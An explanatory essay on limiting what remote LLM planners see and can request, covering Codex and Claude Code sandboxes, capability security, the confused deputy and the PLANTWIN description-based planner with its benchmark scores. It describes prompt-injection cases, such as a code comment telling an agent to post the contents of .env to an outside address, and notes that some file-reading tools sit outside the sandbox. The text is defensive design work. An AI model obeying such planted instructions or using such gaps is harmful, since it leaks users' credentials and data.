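# Least-privilege interfaces between local environments and remote LLM planners

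## What does a remote planner see, and why limit it?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision. In many agents, the model and the software run on separate machines. The model runs in the data centre of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because few users could run it themselves and partly because the provider does not release it. The files, credentials and databases involved in the task stay on a computer owned by the user or their company. The model is then a *remote planner*, and the trusted software on the user's side, which holds the real data and carries out the steps, is the *local runtime*. The *interface* is everything that passes between them: the descriptions and results the planner receives, and the *operations* it may request, which are typed actions such as auditing a module.

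Under *least privilege*, an old rule of computer security, a program should have only the access its task needs. Applying this rule to a remote planner means deciding how much of the local environment the planner should see and which operations it should be able to request. A narrower interface gives more protection but may make the plans worse.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "review the authentication module for security issues and compare it with the payment module". Besides the two modules, the project folder holds a `.env` file with live API keys (secrets that programs use to log in to outside services) and a git history, which records every past change and the name of the person who made it. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a system that keeps such material from the planner.

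An ordinary coding agent works differently. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The first request to the model contains the tools it may call, a description of the sandbox (the boundary around commands that the agent runs), any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory, and finally the developer's request. Bolin's working directory is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, so a user name and a project name leave the machine before the planner has made any tool calls.

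The model returns either a final message or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The runtime executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model stops calling tools.

For the security review, the first calls would presumably print the two modules. The authentication module probably loads its keys from `.env`, so a careful reviewer might reasonably run `cat .env` next to check how, or `git log` to see when a suspicious line was added. Those two commands would put the live keys and the colleagues' names in the prompt, though the developer asked about neither.

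They also stay there, because Codex resends the conversation history with every request, including the tool calls from earlier turns. Bolin explains that this keeps each request independent of anything stored at OpenAI, which suits customers who have opted out of data retention. When the prompt grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted record that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. This compaction saves space, but it isn't a reliable way to delete a secret.

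The planner's requests and the results it receives differ in form. Requests reach the runtime in a fixed structure, so software can check them before acting on them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and in an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a request consists of a tool name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location New York. The result in the same example is a block of text with the temperature and conditions. That is harmless for a weather service, but if the tool reads files or queries a customer database, the text could contain anything.

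The remote planner also receives error messages. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that the software on the user's side pass tool execution errors to the language model, so that the model can correct its arguments and retry. This helps the model complete tasks, but it can also disclose local information in a way that is easy to overlook. For example, the error text from a failed database login can include a host name or an account name.

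### What current products limit

Coding agents come with controls, which OpenAI and Anthropic document in some detail for Codex and Claude Code. Most of these controls govern what the agent can do and what it can access.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By default, commands on a user's machine have no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. Codex can read files in that workspace without asking. Even in read-only mode, Codex can still inspect files, though it needs approval to edit them or run commands.

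Turning off the network only partly limits disclosure. It stops a command from sending `.env` to a stranger's server, but the runtime can still include the output of `cat .env` in its next request to the model. The agent needs these requests to work, and the restriction on commands does not apply to them. Bolin also notes that Codex applies the sandbox only to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

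Users can block access to particular files. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies access to every `.env` file while leaving the rest of the project open. Codex cloud, which runs both the planner and its commands on OpenAI's machines, makes configured secrets available to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts work. Both measures limit what the planner sees, but they can only withhold a file or secret entirely, not hide part of it.

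According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Sandboxed commands can write to only a few directories, but by default they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to withhold. The agent's own Read tool runs outside the sandbox, so a sandbox rule against reading `.env` blocks `cat .env`, but the Read tool can still open the file unless a permission rule prevents it. University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* devotes a table to the division between sandbox and permission rules, which suggests that an administrator could easily get it wrong.

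A user can also list a credential for masking. Sandboxed commands then receive a placeholder, and a proxy on the user's machine inserts the real value into outgoing requests to approved hosts. The planner can therefore use a key without seeing it. On Linux, a command that prints a masked file shows the placeholder in place of the token, while on macOS the read fails. Masking protects only the credentials the user has listed, and if a search pattern meant to find the secret inside a file matches nothing, the file stays fully readable by default.

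The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) principles require users to consent explicitly to all data access and operations. This consent determines whether a file is uploaded but does not limit the upload to what the task needs. Yu and colleagues point out that the protocol does not constrain the context that accompanies a tool call.

Yu and colleagues conclude that existing mechanisms mostly control what an agent can do, only coarsely control what it can reach, and do not control how much detail the planner observes once it has access. They are arguing for their own system, and in their comparison they give Claude Code's sandbox no credit for limiting what the planner observes, which is a little harsh now that masking exists. For ordinary files, the product documentation supports their assessment. The planner receives the source code of both modules as raw text.

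### Two threats

Whether that is a problem depends on what one fears, and there are two quite separate things to fear.

One party that can learn from what a remote planner sees is the model's provider. Security researchers call a party *honest-but-curious* if it follows the protocol but may try to learn from everything it receives. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to cloud models and treats everything in a message to the model as disclosed, regardless of how long the provider promises to keep it. It defines a piece of information as over-disclosed if the subtask doesn't need it in any form, or if the message contains a more specific form than the subtask needs. Inferences that follow from the task itself don't count, such as a provider learning from a search for dentists that the user wants a dentist.

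Seeam and colleagues studied assistants that find medical providers, but their definition of over-disclosure also applies to code. The planner's provider is bound to learn that the project has an authentication module and a payment module, since the developer asked about them. But the developers' names are irrelevant to a security review, and an exact file path is more specific than the planner needs to tell the two modules apart. If the same agent worked on a bug in a customer's invoice that morning and kept its context, it may still be sending the invoice to the provider in the afternoon. Seeam and colleagues treat such leftovers from earlier tasks as a separate form of over-disclosure.

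The other threat is that the planner misuses its access. It may make a mistake, such as deleting a file that it took for a duplicate. It may also act on a *prompt injection*, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a comment in the payment module contains an instruction to post the contents of `.env` to a certain address. The comment's author has no right to the keys in that file, but the agent does, so the author gets the keys if the planner follows the instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, class this as a *confused deputy* problem, an old term for an intermediary that acts with authority the original requester may not have. They add that the things an agent reads, such as an email inbox, are both resources that need protecting and places where strangers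 can leave instructions.

The controls in current products largely address this second threat. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents filesystem isolation as particularly important for preventing a prompt-injected Claude from modifying sensitive system files. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own network policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Such rules matter because code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns. These controls do little for a company worried only about what OpenAI or Anthropic might learn.

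| Limit | Against a curious provider | Against misused access |
|---|---|---|
| No network access for commands | None: the runtime still sends results to the model | Blocks direct transfer to third parties |
| Write limits and approval prompts | Little | Prevent or interrupt damage |
| Denied reads for chosen files | Complete for those files, if the rule covers every tool | Complete for those files, on the same condition |
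| Descriptions in place of file contents | Hide the text, though structure can still be revealing | The planner cannot repeat a secret it never received, but it can still request a harmful operation |
| A short list of operations with local checks | Helps if the results are small | Confines what a misled planner can request |

The last two rows overlap less than they appear to. A planner that sees only descriptions can still wreck the project if it has an unrestricted shell, while one that can only read files can't damage the project but will still send every line of it to the provider.

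### Alternatives to a limited view

A limited view takes work to build, and there are four familiar ways to avoid building one.

The simplest approach is to trust the provider's contract, though terms vary considerably by account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company does not train models on code sent to Claude Code under commercial terms unless the customer opts in, and it normally retains commercial customers' data for 30 days. For consumers who allow training on their data, the period is five years. Under zero data retention, a stricter arrangement described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores neither prompts nor responses after returning the answer. However, the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their successors require 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise, several features fall outside the arrangement, and Anthropic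 may keep a session flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. Such terms matter a great deal to customers worried about a later breach or the use of their data in training, but they don't reduce what the planner sees or protect against a misled planner, and customers have to take compliance largely on trust.

Pattern-based redaction removes recognisable secrets before a request leaves the machine. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio combine search patterns for strings of a known shape with software that recognises names. This works well for email addresses and keys in standard formats, but badly for a password typed straight into source code, which looks like any other string. Yu and colleagues tested redaction on 60 synthetic tasks and found that it missed 16.5% of the sensitive items, with most failures in coding tasks of this kind. Redaction can also remove too much. In an example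 from Seeam and colleagues, a filter that strips out names makes it impossible to place an order for two cakes from Alice's Bakery. Even when redaction works, it leaves the rest of the file intact, including its structure and logic. For volunteered session transcripts, Anthropic redacts known key and token patterns before upload but leaves source code and file contents unchanged, which is the usual scope of the method.

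Running everything locally removes the remote planner and with it the curious provider. Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the same programming interface, so a user may be able to keep the agent without the cloud model. The drawback is weaker planning. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the best local model scored 0.567 for plan quality, against 0.810 for the best cloud planner with a limited view. However, the largest local model they tried had 9 billion parameters, so the result has little bearing on a company that can run a much larger open model on its own servers. Such a company would still face the second threat in full, because a local planner with access to everything can make the same mistakes and be misled by the same comment in the payment module.

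*Confidential computing* runs the large cloud model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates data during computation even from the cloud operator. Of the four alternatives, it comes closest to answering the first threat, because the protection relies on hardware rather than a promise. It needs specialized processors and a provider willing to serve its models that way. Yu and colleagues object that it leaves open how much information the planner should receive. This objection is strongest for misuse, because an isolated model that has read the keys can still put them into a request to another service.

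Each of these can be combined with limiting what the planner sees. A bank might well sign a retention agreement, redact what it can, and still prefer that the planner never receive the payment code.

### What the designer has to decide

Building a limited view comes down to three choices: which operations exist, what each one returns, and how much may accumulate.

The shell tool in Codex is formally a single operation, but it accepts any command, so in practice it can perform every other operation. Yu and colleagues replace it with a catalogue of specific operations, such as a security audit of one object or a comparison of two. For the developer's request, their planner receives three entries, labelled as an authentication module, a payment module and a container of secrets, and a few links between them. It requests an audit of each module and then a comparison of the findings, and the runtime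 does this work on the real files.

Limiting a remote planner to a few operations protects little if their results are too detailed. For example, an audit of two code modules could return the offending lines, a list of findings by type and severity, or only a pass or fail for each module. The lines reveal the most code, but they are also the most useful for comparing the modules. If the audit reports only that both passed, it reveals very little, but the developer learns almost nothing about how they differ.

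Designers most easily overlook accumulation, because each answer can be harmless on its own while twenty answers about the same file identify it. Yu and colleagues give each object a *disclosure budget*. They keep a running total of what has been disclosed about the object and refuse further requests once the total reaches the limit. Few systems seem to do this. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents receive authority to act, and they name limits on aggregation as one of the two main remaining gaps. Keeping a total for only one conversation would not be enough, because the leftovers that Seeam and colleagues describe come from earlier tasks.

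## What do least privilege and capabilities require of an interface?

Operating-system designers faced a version of these choices in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one computer and one user's program could read or damage another's files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew eight design principles from that experience. One, least privilege, applies to every user and every program. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Their example is the military need-to-know rule, so the principle covers what a program learns as well as what it does.

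Three of their other principles apply directly to a remote planner. *Fail-safe defaults* means starting from no access and listing what is permitted. People quickly notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it blocks legitimate work, but they may not notice one in a list of exclusions, since it allows access that should have been blocked. OpenAI's sample Codex profile, which bans `.env` files, is a list of exclusions. If the developer keeps a second copy of the keys in `settings.json`, the planner can read them without any visible error.

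*Complete mediation* means that every access to every object is checked. The Claude Code sandbox falls short of this because the Read tool runs outside it. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the checking code small enough to inspect, because ordinary use rarely exercises the unwanted paths through a system. In an agent, this code belongs to the *gatekeeper*, the local component that checks each requested operation before running it and filters the result. A reviewer can plausibly read all the code of a gatekeeper for a dozen typed operations, but one that has to predict the effects of any shell command would be much harder to review.

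Saltzer and Schroeder present the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The principles also don't specify how a system should record who holds which right. There are two main ways to do this.

### One file, two ways to record a right

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use a small system with three users and three files:

| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
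|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An *access-control list* stores one column of this table with the file. The list for `/u/markm/foo` contains Alice and Carol, each with the right to write. To write to the file, a program that Alice started gives the operating system the path as text. The system looks up whose program it is, finds Alice on the list and opens the file.

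A *capability* system stores the rows instead. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Alice's program holds one capability for reading `/etc/passwd` and another for writing to `/u/markm/foo`. To write to `/u/markm/foo`, the program uses the second capability, which both identifies the file and authorizes the write. The program cannot even request `/etc/motd`, because it holds nothing that refers to that file.

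In one of the earliest designs, the supervisor (the core of the operating system) kept a list of capabilities for each computation, and programs referred to an entry only by its number in the list. A program that changed the number, say, from 3 to 4, either selected another entry in its own list or got an error.

Both arrangements come from the same table, but Miller and colleagues call the common belief that they are equivalent a myth, because the table is a snapshot and omits the rules for changing it. Access-control lists must name the parties they admit, which is only manageable if those parties rarely change, so in practice they name user accounts. Every program that Alice starts then has all of Alice's rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights, so Alice could start a text editor that can reach only one file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On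 access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

The difference matters for agents because the operating system treats a coding agent started from a developer's account like any other program the developer runs. Unless something else restricts it, the agent can open whatever the developer can.

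### Passing a right on and taking it back

*Delegation* is passing a right to another program or person. If Alice's program sends Bob's program its capability for `/u/markm/foo`, Bob's program can write to the file too. With an access-control list, someone who can edit the list would have to add Bob, and every program he runs would gain the right.

*Attenuation* is passing on a weaker right than one holds. A program that can read and write a file might give a helper only the right to read it. For agents, Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the user through the company operating the agent to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-formed system, authority can only weaken along this chain.

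*Revocation* is withdrawing a right. Critics of capabilities have long said that it is impossible, since nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it. Miller and colleagues answer with a construction from the 1970s. Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, which relays his requests to the file, instead of her capability for the file itself, and she keeps the power to turn it off. Once she does, Bob and anyone he passed his capability to still hold it, but it no longer does anything. A forwarder that relayed only read requests would also attenuate the right.

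The local runtime is well placed to act as a forwarder, because every request from the planner already passes through it. But a forwarder can only stop future requests. Once the runtime has sent a file's text to the provider in a prompt, revoking access to the file does not undo that.

Another common objection is that capabilities spread uncontrollably because any holder can copy them to anyone. Miller and colleagues reply that in most real capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. Alice's program therefore can't pass the file to Bob if it has no route to him. The objection is stronger against systems in which a capability is just a secret string of bits, because such a string, like anything written in a prompt, can go wherever data can.

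### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler a licence to write to files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics about its own use there. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

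The obvious fixes don't work very well. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the compiler. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

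The trouble arose because the user supplied the file's name, the compiler's licence supplied the right to write to it, and the operating system combined the two. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing records. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe a similar approach on Unix, in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited rights, then passes the compiler the open file instead of a name.

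Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for a right that takes effect without the program selecting it, as when a door opens automatically for anyone authorized to enter. Removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but doesn't rule it out, because a program that tries every key it holds on every door can still use a key for the wrong purpose.

Papers on agents sometimes conflate this problem with excess access. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a confused deputy as a component that someone tricks into misusing a capability it should not have held. That fits part of Hardy's story, since the compiler could write to a whole directory when it needed one file. But Hardy also points out that the statistics file needs protection. Even with access to that file alone, the least it could work with, the compiler would overwrite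 the statistics if a user named the file as the destination for debugging output. Miller and colleagues identify the fault as using a right for the wrong purpose, whether or not the program should have that right. Trimming an agent's access limits what a hostile instruction can reach, but the agent may still misuse the access it needs.

### What a planner can hold

The hostile comment in the payment module works the same way as the Tymshare incident. The comment's author supplies the name `.env`, and the developer's account supplies the right to read the file.

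A planner with file paths and a shell can easily find other files by guessing. The path `src/payment/charge.py` shows how the company organises its code, and from it the planner can guess nearby paths such as `src/payment/keys.py`. If the guess is right, the shell will open the file as long as the account can open it and the sandbox does not block it.

Suppose instead that the runtime registers the payment module as `artifact_17` and records in its own table that, during this task, the planner may request an audit of `artifact_17` or a comparison with the authentication module. The handle is *opaque*, meaning its text contains no information about the file's location or content, so the planner can't turn it into a path to a neighbouring file. The planner also can't print the module, because the table doesn't list that operation for the handle. If the planner invents `artifact_18`, the runtime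 refuses the request because the table has either no entry for that handle or one that this task doesn't cover.

The planner receives the handle "artifact_17" only as text, so the handle is not itself a capability, although it looks like one. The planner can repeat the text anywhere, the provider can log it, and a hostile comment can include it. A long, random handle would prevent guessing but would not be secret from anyone who sees the prompt. The numbered list in the early design is a better model. Its numbers were not secret, and a number worked only because the supervisor looked it up in the list belonging to that computation.

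So the local runtime has to hold the right. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) builds PORTICO, a gatekeeper for coding agents, on this basis. Its handles are runtime-side references, each bound to a task, a resource and a permitted effect. A file's name may stay in the conversation after access to it has ended, but PORTICO blocks any operation on the file without a new grant. The planner can ask for more access and explain why. PORTICO treats the request as evidence, but the explanation alone cannot authorise anything.

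The design works only if every request goes through the gatekeeper and the catalogue correctly maps each call to the resources and effects involved. Santos-Grueiro notes that this mapping is particularly important for a shell, because one shell tool can touch many resources in many ways. Unlike `audit(artifact_17)`, which has one meaning, a command such as `make test` can do different things depending on what the project's build file contains when it runs.

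Even with perfect enforcement, handles don't fully solve the confused deputy problem for a language model. A planner might hold handles for two customers' invoices, with permission to email either one. If the first invoice contains an instruction to send the second to the first customer, the planner can follow it using only genuine handles and permitted operations. Miller and colleagues say that a program avoids confusion by keeping each right tied to the purpose it was received for, which a conventional program can do in its code. A language model reads its handles and the hostile text in the same prompt, and nothing guarantees that the text won't affect how it uses the handles.

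The runtime can do some of this for it, for example by recording that the second invoice may go only to the second customer. Surapani and colleagues want the check to also consider where the content that prompted a request came from and who delegated the authority. That seems right to me in principle, although a gatekeeper often can't identify which sentence in a long prompt led to a given request.

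### What "capability" means in papers on agents

Some of this literature uses "capability" in senses other than its computer security one, so a reader who assumes a single meaning throughout will misread parts of it.

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro uses "capability" in a sense fairly close to the original, to mean a permission for a particular resource and effect, which the planner exercises through a handle. Surapani and colleagues use the word for tools themselves, such as database queries and file operations, which is roughly what other papers call operations. A capability in this sense needn't carry any right, since an agent can know of a tool that it has no permission to use.

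Some defences against prompt injection use "capability" to mean a label attached to a piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may receive it. Such labels existed earlier under other names. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that gave every file a program output the highest secrecy level of anything the program had encountered.

In most writing about AI, however, a capability is something a model is able to do. Iyer and Babu use this sense when they ask whether a model can select the right tool and supply valid arguments. But the "capability minimization" in their title means showing the model fewer dangerous tools, which reduces its access without changing its abilities.

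### Five places to set the limit

"The least access the task needs" is ambiguous until someone says where the limit applies. For an agent, there are at least five places, shown here for the security review:

| Where the limit applies | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The planner sees `audit` and `compare`, and no shell | Misuse of the visible tools |
| A single call | The runtime allows an audit of the payment module during this task | The settings of that audit |
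| Arguments | `audit` accepts a module's handle and a choice from a fixed list of checks | What the audit returns |
| Returned data | The planner receives the type and severity of each finding, without source lines | What many results reveal together |
| Delegation to sub-agents | A sub-agent that writes the comparison receives the findings but no handles | What the sub-agent does with the findings |

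Limiting which tools the model can see is the crudest measure. In Iyer and Babu's example, an agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. If those tools are visible while the agent reads a stranger's email, safety depends on the model refusing any instructions the email contains. Hiding a tool protects only if the runtime also rejects calls to it, because a model can produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list. Santos-Grueiro adds a reason to hide tools even when a later check would block them: the model may keep planning around an option it can see.

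Iyer and Babu state that their method does not prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool or misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation. An agent allowed to send one email can still send it to the wrong person, so the runtime has to check the recipient as well as the tool. Such checks are much easier when an argument comes from a short list. The shell's main argument is an entire command, so limiting it means interpreting a programming language.

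Sub-agents need their own limits because they may have separate memories and credentials, which Surapani and colleagues identify as an opportunity for authority to drift. Letting a sub-agent inherit everything its parent holds defeats the purpose of the parent's limits.

### Reading is more than one right

The classical theory is least helpful for returned data because it mostly treats reading as a single right. Saltzer and Schroeder divide stored information into partitions and protect everything in a partition uniformly, so permission to read a file is permission to read all of it.

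As a deliberate simplification, their tutorial concentrates on direct access, in which a program loads data from memory and the hardware either allows it or doesn't. They knew that an owner might want to release only the average of a set of figures, or only the salaries below $15,000. They left such rules to other research and noted that statistical tests might reveal hidden values to someone who never had direct access. They also admitted that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to treat direct and indirect access differently.

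Their *protected subsystem* comes closest to what a remote planner needs. It is a set of programs with exclusive access to certain data, and other programs can call it only at specified entry points. The programs inside can therefore enforce any rule that can be written as code, such as returning an average while withholding the individual figures. A local runtime with a fixed set of operations is a protected subsystem called by a language model.

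Saltzer and Schroeder also give an example from an airline. A reservation agent can cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for certain flights. Both agents use the same bookings, but a single right to read them would give the reservation agent the passenger list, which the airline might want to withhold so that a manager reviews any police request for it.

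All-or-nothing reading suited many conventional programs, such as compilers, reasonably well because they needed the exact data. A planner often needs much less. It may only need to know that a payment module exists and handles payments to decide that the module should be audited. It might need the type of each finding to choose between two repairs, and it probably needs the code to write the repair itself. Least privilege therefore applies to how much of a file the planner reads, as well as to which file it reads. Seeam and colleagues apply the same idea to messages in their definition of over-disclosure.

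Choosing how much detail to send a planner is harder than choosing which file a program may open. When a conventional program lacks a permission it needs, it usually stops with an error, and someone fixes the permission. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder could recommend refusing access by default. A planner that receives too little detail will usually return a plan anyway, and the plan may be worse without anyone noticing.

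## Can a planner work from a description instead of the files?

We can find out how much detail a planner needs by withholding some and scoring the plans. Yu and colleagues did this with PLANTWIN, software that sits between a local agent and a cloud model and never sends the model a file. The planner receives a short description of each file in a standard format and a list of operations it may request. They call these operations "capabilities", but not in the computer security sense.

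They call the full set of descriptions a *digital twin*. It keeps what a planner needs to choose its next step and deliberately omits what would help someone reconstruct the file.

### From a file to a description

The local runtime builds each description in four stages. Take one file from the security review, `payment_handler.py`.

The runtime first works out what the file is and what an operation could do with it, a step called *extraction*. It assigns the file one of six kinds: code file, document, log stream, structured record, configuration or secret container. It also assigns a semantic class, which is the file's role in the project (here, "payment module"), and tags for possible uses, such as comparison. PLANTWIN can do this with fixed rules based on file extensions and text patterns, or with a language model small enough to run on the user's machine.

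*Redaction* comes next. Search patterns remove names, email addresses, paths, host names, ticket numbers, keys and similar identifiers. Keyword rules handle material with no fixed format, such as git metadata.

In the third stage, *generalisation*, the runtime replaces exact values with broad buckets. A size becomes small, medium or large, a date becomes today, recent or stale, and a count becomes one, few or many. A 14,212-byte payment module changed last Tuesday might become "medium" and "recent". Knowing that the file changed recently could help a planner, but the exact byte count would mainly help someone recognise the file.

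Finally, in *schema projection*, the runtime copies what remains into a fixed form. The result for the payment module might look like this, with PLANTWIN's field names and invented values:

```json
{
  "object_id": "artifact_17",
  "kind": "code_file",
  "semantic_class": "payment_module",
  "sensitivity": "high",
  "freshness": "recent",
  "size_bucket": "medium",
  "contains": ["api_calls", "credential_references"],
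  "usable_for": ["compare", "security_audit"],
  "confidence": 0.91
}
```

PLANTWIN's form has no field for a file name, a path, a quotation or free text. This is the main difference from ordinary redaction, which has to recognise a password to remove it. As long as the form's labels come from a fixed vocabulary, no field can hold a password, even an unrecognised one.

The planner also receives links between the objects. The objects and links form a *typed graph*, in which each link has a type such as dependency, similarity or conflict. In the security review, a link from the payment module to the secret container, which stands for `.env`, would show the planner that the module relies on stored secrets without revealing them. The links also help the planner put its steps in a sensible order, which would be harder with only a list of the objects.

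In the published procedure, the runtime sends the planner the graph and the catalogue of operations. The planner must also learn what the developer wants, but Yu and colleagues describe no filter for the developer's request, which leaves a gap in the design. "Review the authentication module" is harmless enough, but if a developer included a customer's name in the request, the name would presumably reach the provider.

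### From a plan to a result

The planner replies with a list of steps. Each step has an identifier, an operation, its inputs, the output the planner expects and a policy note, which can state that the step needs a person's approval. A plan for the security review might look like this:

| Step | Operation | Inputs | Expected output | Policy note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security audit | `artifact_16` (authentication module) | Findings | None |
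| 2 | Security audit | `artifact_17` (payment module) | Findings | None |
| 3 | Comparison | Findings from steps 1 and 2 | Differences | None |
| 4 | Summary | Differences from step 3 | Anonymised summary | None |

The plan contains no code, and the planner cannot run any of it directly. The gatekeeper checks each step in turn to confirm that the operation is allowed for that type of object, and it rejects the step if the result would push any object over its disclosure budget. If the policy note requires approval, a person must also approve the step. The runtime performs the operation on the real file only after the step has cleared these requirements.

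The result then goes through redaction, generalisation and schema projection, just as the file did. It can skip extraction because the operation's specification already fixes its type. Suppose the audit finds a password on line 88 of `payment_handler.py`. The planner might receive one finding for the payment module, a hard-coded credential of high severity, which is enough for the comparison in step 3. The developer will also want the line number, which the runtime could show locally because the full finding never left the machine.

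In the published design, the gatekeeper asks a person for approval when the policy note requires it, but the planner writes that note as part of the plan, so a mistaken or misled planner could leave it out. It would be safer for the runtime to keep its own list of operations that need approval. Yu and colleagues may intend something like this, since they reserve approval for operations that change things, such as modifying a file or sending a request to an outside service. Their tests don't settle this, because all eight operations in the catalogue only read and analyse, and the gatekeeper never had to ask anyone in 60 tasks. They warn against taking that result as evidence that approvals would be rare in practice.

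### How the plans were scored

Yu and colleagues wrote the 60 tasks from templates based on their own experience of similar work. The tasks cover ten domains, including coding, document review, debugging, data pipelines and security incident response. Each file or record in a task contains three to eight sensitive items, such as email addresses, login credentials or internal host names. The benchmark doesn't include planted hostile files, several people sharing one system, or practising engineers with real requests.

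The four cloud planners were Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each planned from the full text, from redacted text and from PLANTWIN's description, which makes twelve configurations. Six small local models and a set of hand-written keyword rules bring the total to nineteen. None of the planners came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Yu and colleagues expect the results to hold for those companies' models but did not test this.

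Every task has a key, a list of the operations that a good plan should contain. *Precision* is the share of the plan's approved operations that appear in the key, and *recall* is the share of the key's operations that appear in the plan. The *plan quality score* combines the two in a standard measure called F1, averaged over the tasks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key for the security review lists an audit, a comparison and a summary. A plan with an audit, a comparison and an irrelevant third operation has a precision and recall of two thirds, so it scores 0.67. A plan with only an audit has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so it scores 0.50. A plan that includes all eight operations in the catalogue has perfect recall but a precision of three eighths, so it scores 0.55.

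So the score measures how well a plan matches someone's list, not whether the runtime then found a real security flaw. As defined, it also leaves out which file an operation applies to, so a plan that audited the wrong module could receive full marks.

The keyword rules, which match words in a task to operations without using a language model, scored 0.653. A planner has to do noticeably better than that before its score is much evidence of planning.

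### What the description cost

| Planner | Full text | Redacted text | Description | Loss from full text to description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 | 4.2% |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 2.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 | 17.2% |

Three planners lost little when they worked from a description instead of the files. Gemini lost much more and ended up barely above the keyword rules. Its precision fell from 0.833 to 0.604, so it requested many operations that the key didn't list. It also completed only 55 of the 60 tasks. If the other five counted as zero, the completed ones would average about 0.75, so the unfinished tasks would explain only part of the loss.

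Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger planners are better at multi-step reasoning over a description. They point to security incident response, where Kimi scored 0.74 from the description and Gemini scored 0.48. But with the full text, Gemini scored 0.88 in the same domain and Kimi scored 0.80. Gemini could evidently plan these tasks but had trouble doing so from a description, and a company couldn't have predicted this from its scores on ordinary files.

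The averages also hide differences between domains. All four planners scored lower with the description than with the files in frontend development, API integration, ML operations and security incident response. GLM, for example, fell from 0.90 to 0.67 in frontend development. But in document review, all four scored higher with the description, and GLM rose from 0.40 to 0.75. These gains raise the overall averages. The coding, document and debugging domains have only 14 tasks between them, so a few unusual documents could account for much of the improvement.

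The gains may also come from hints about the right answer. The description tags each object with what it is good for, and some tags closely resemble the names of operations. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a requirements document carries the tag `extract_constraints`, which is also an operation in the catalogue. The planners using descriptions also received a special prompt that explained the format and the operations. This help is fine in a product, but in an experiment it makes it hard to tell how much the planner lost by not seeing the files.

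### Is the loss really negligible?

Yu and colleagues describe the three better planners as statistically indistinguishable from full-text planning. For Kimi, they found no significant difference between the two conditions across 58 tasks (p = 0.555). That value includes a correction for multiple comparisons, which raises p-values to limit false positives. Without the correction, it is about 0.08, close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

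Even a high p-value wouldn't show that the conditions are equal, only that this test didn't detect a difference. To claim equality, Yu and colleagues would need a different test, in which they set the largest acceptable loss, say 0.05, and show that the data rule out anything larger. They might not be able to show this with 58 tasks whose scores vary this much.

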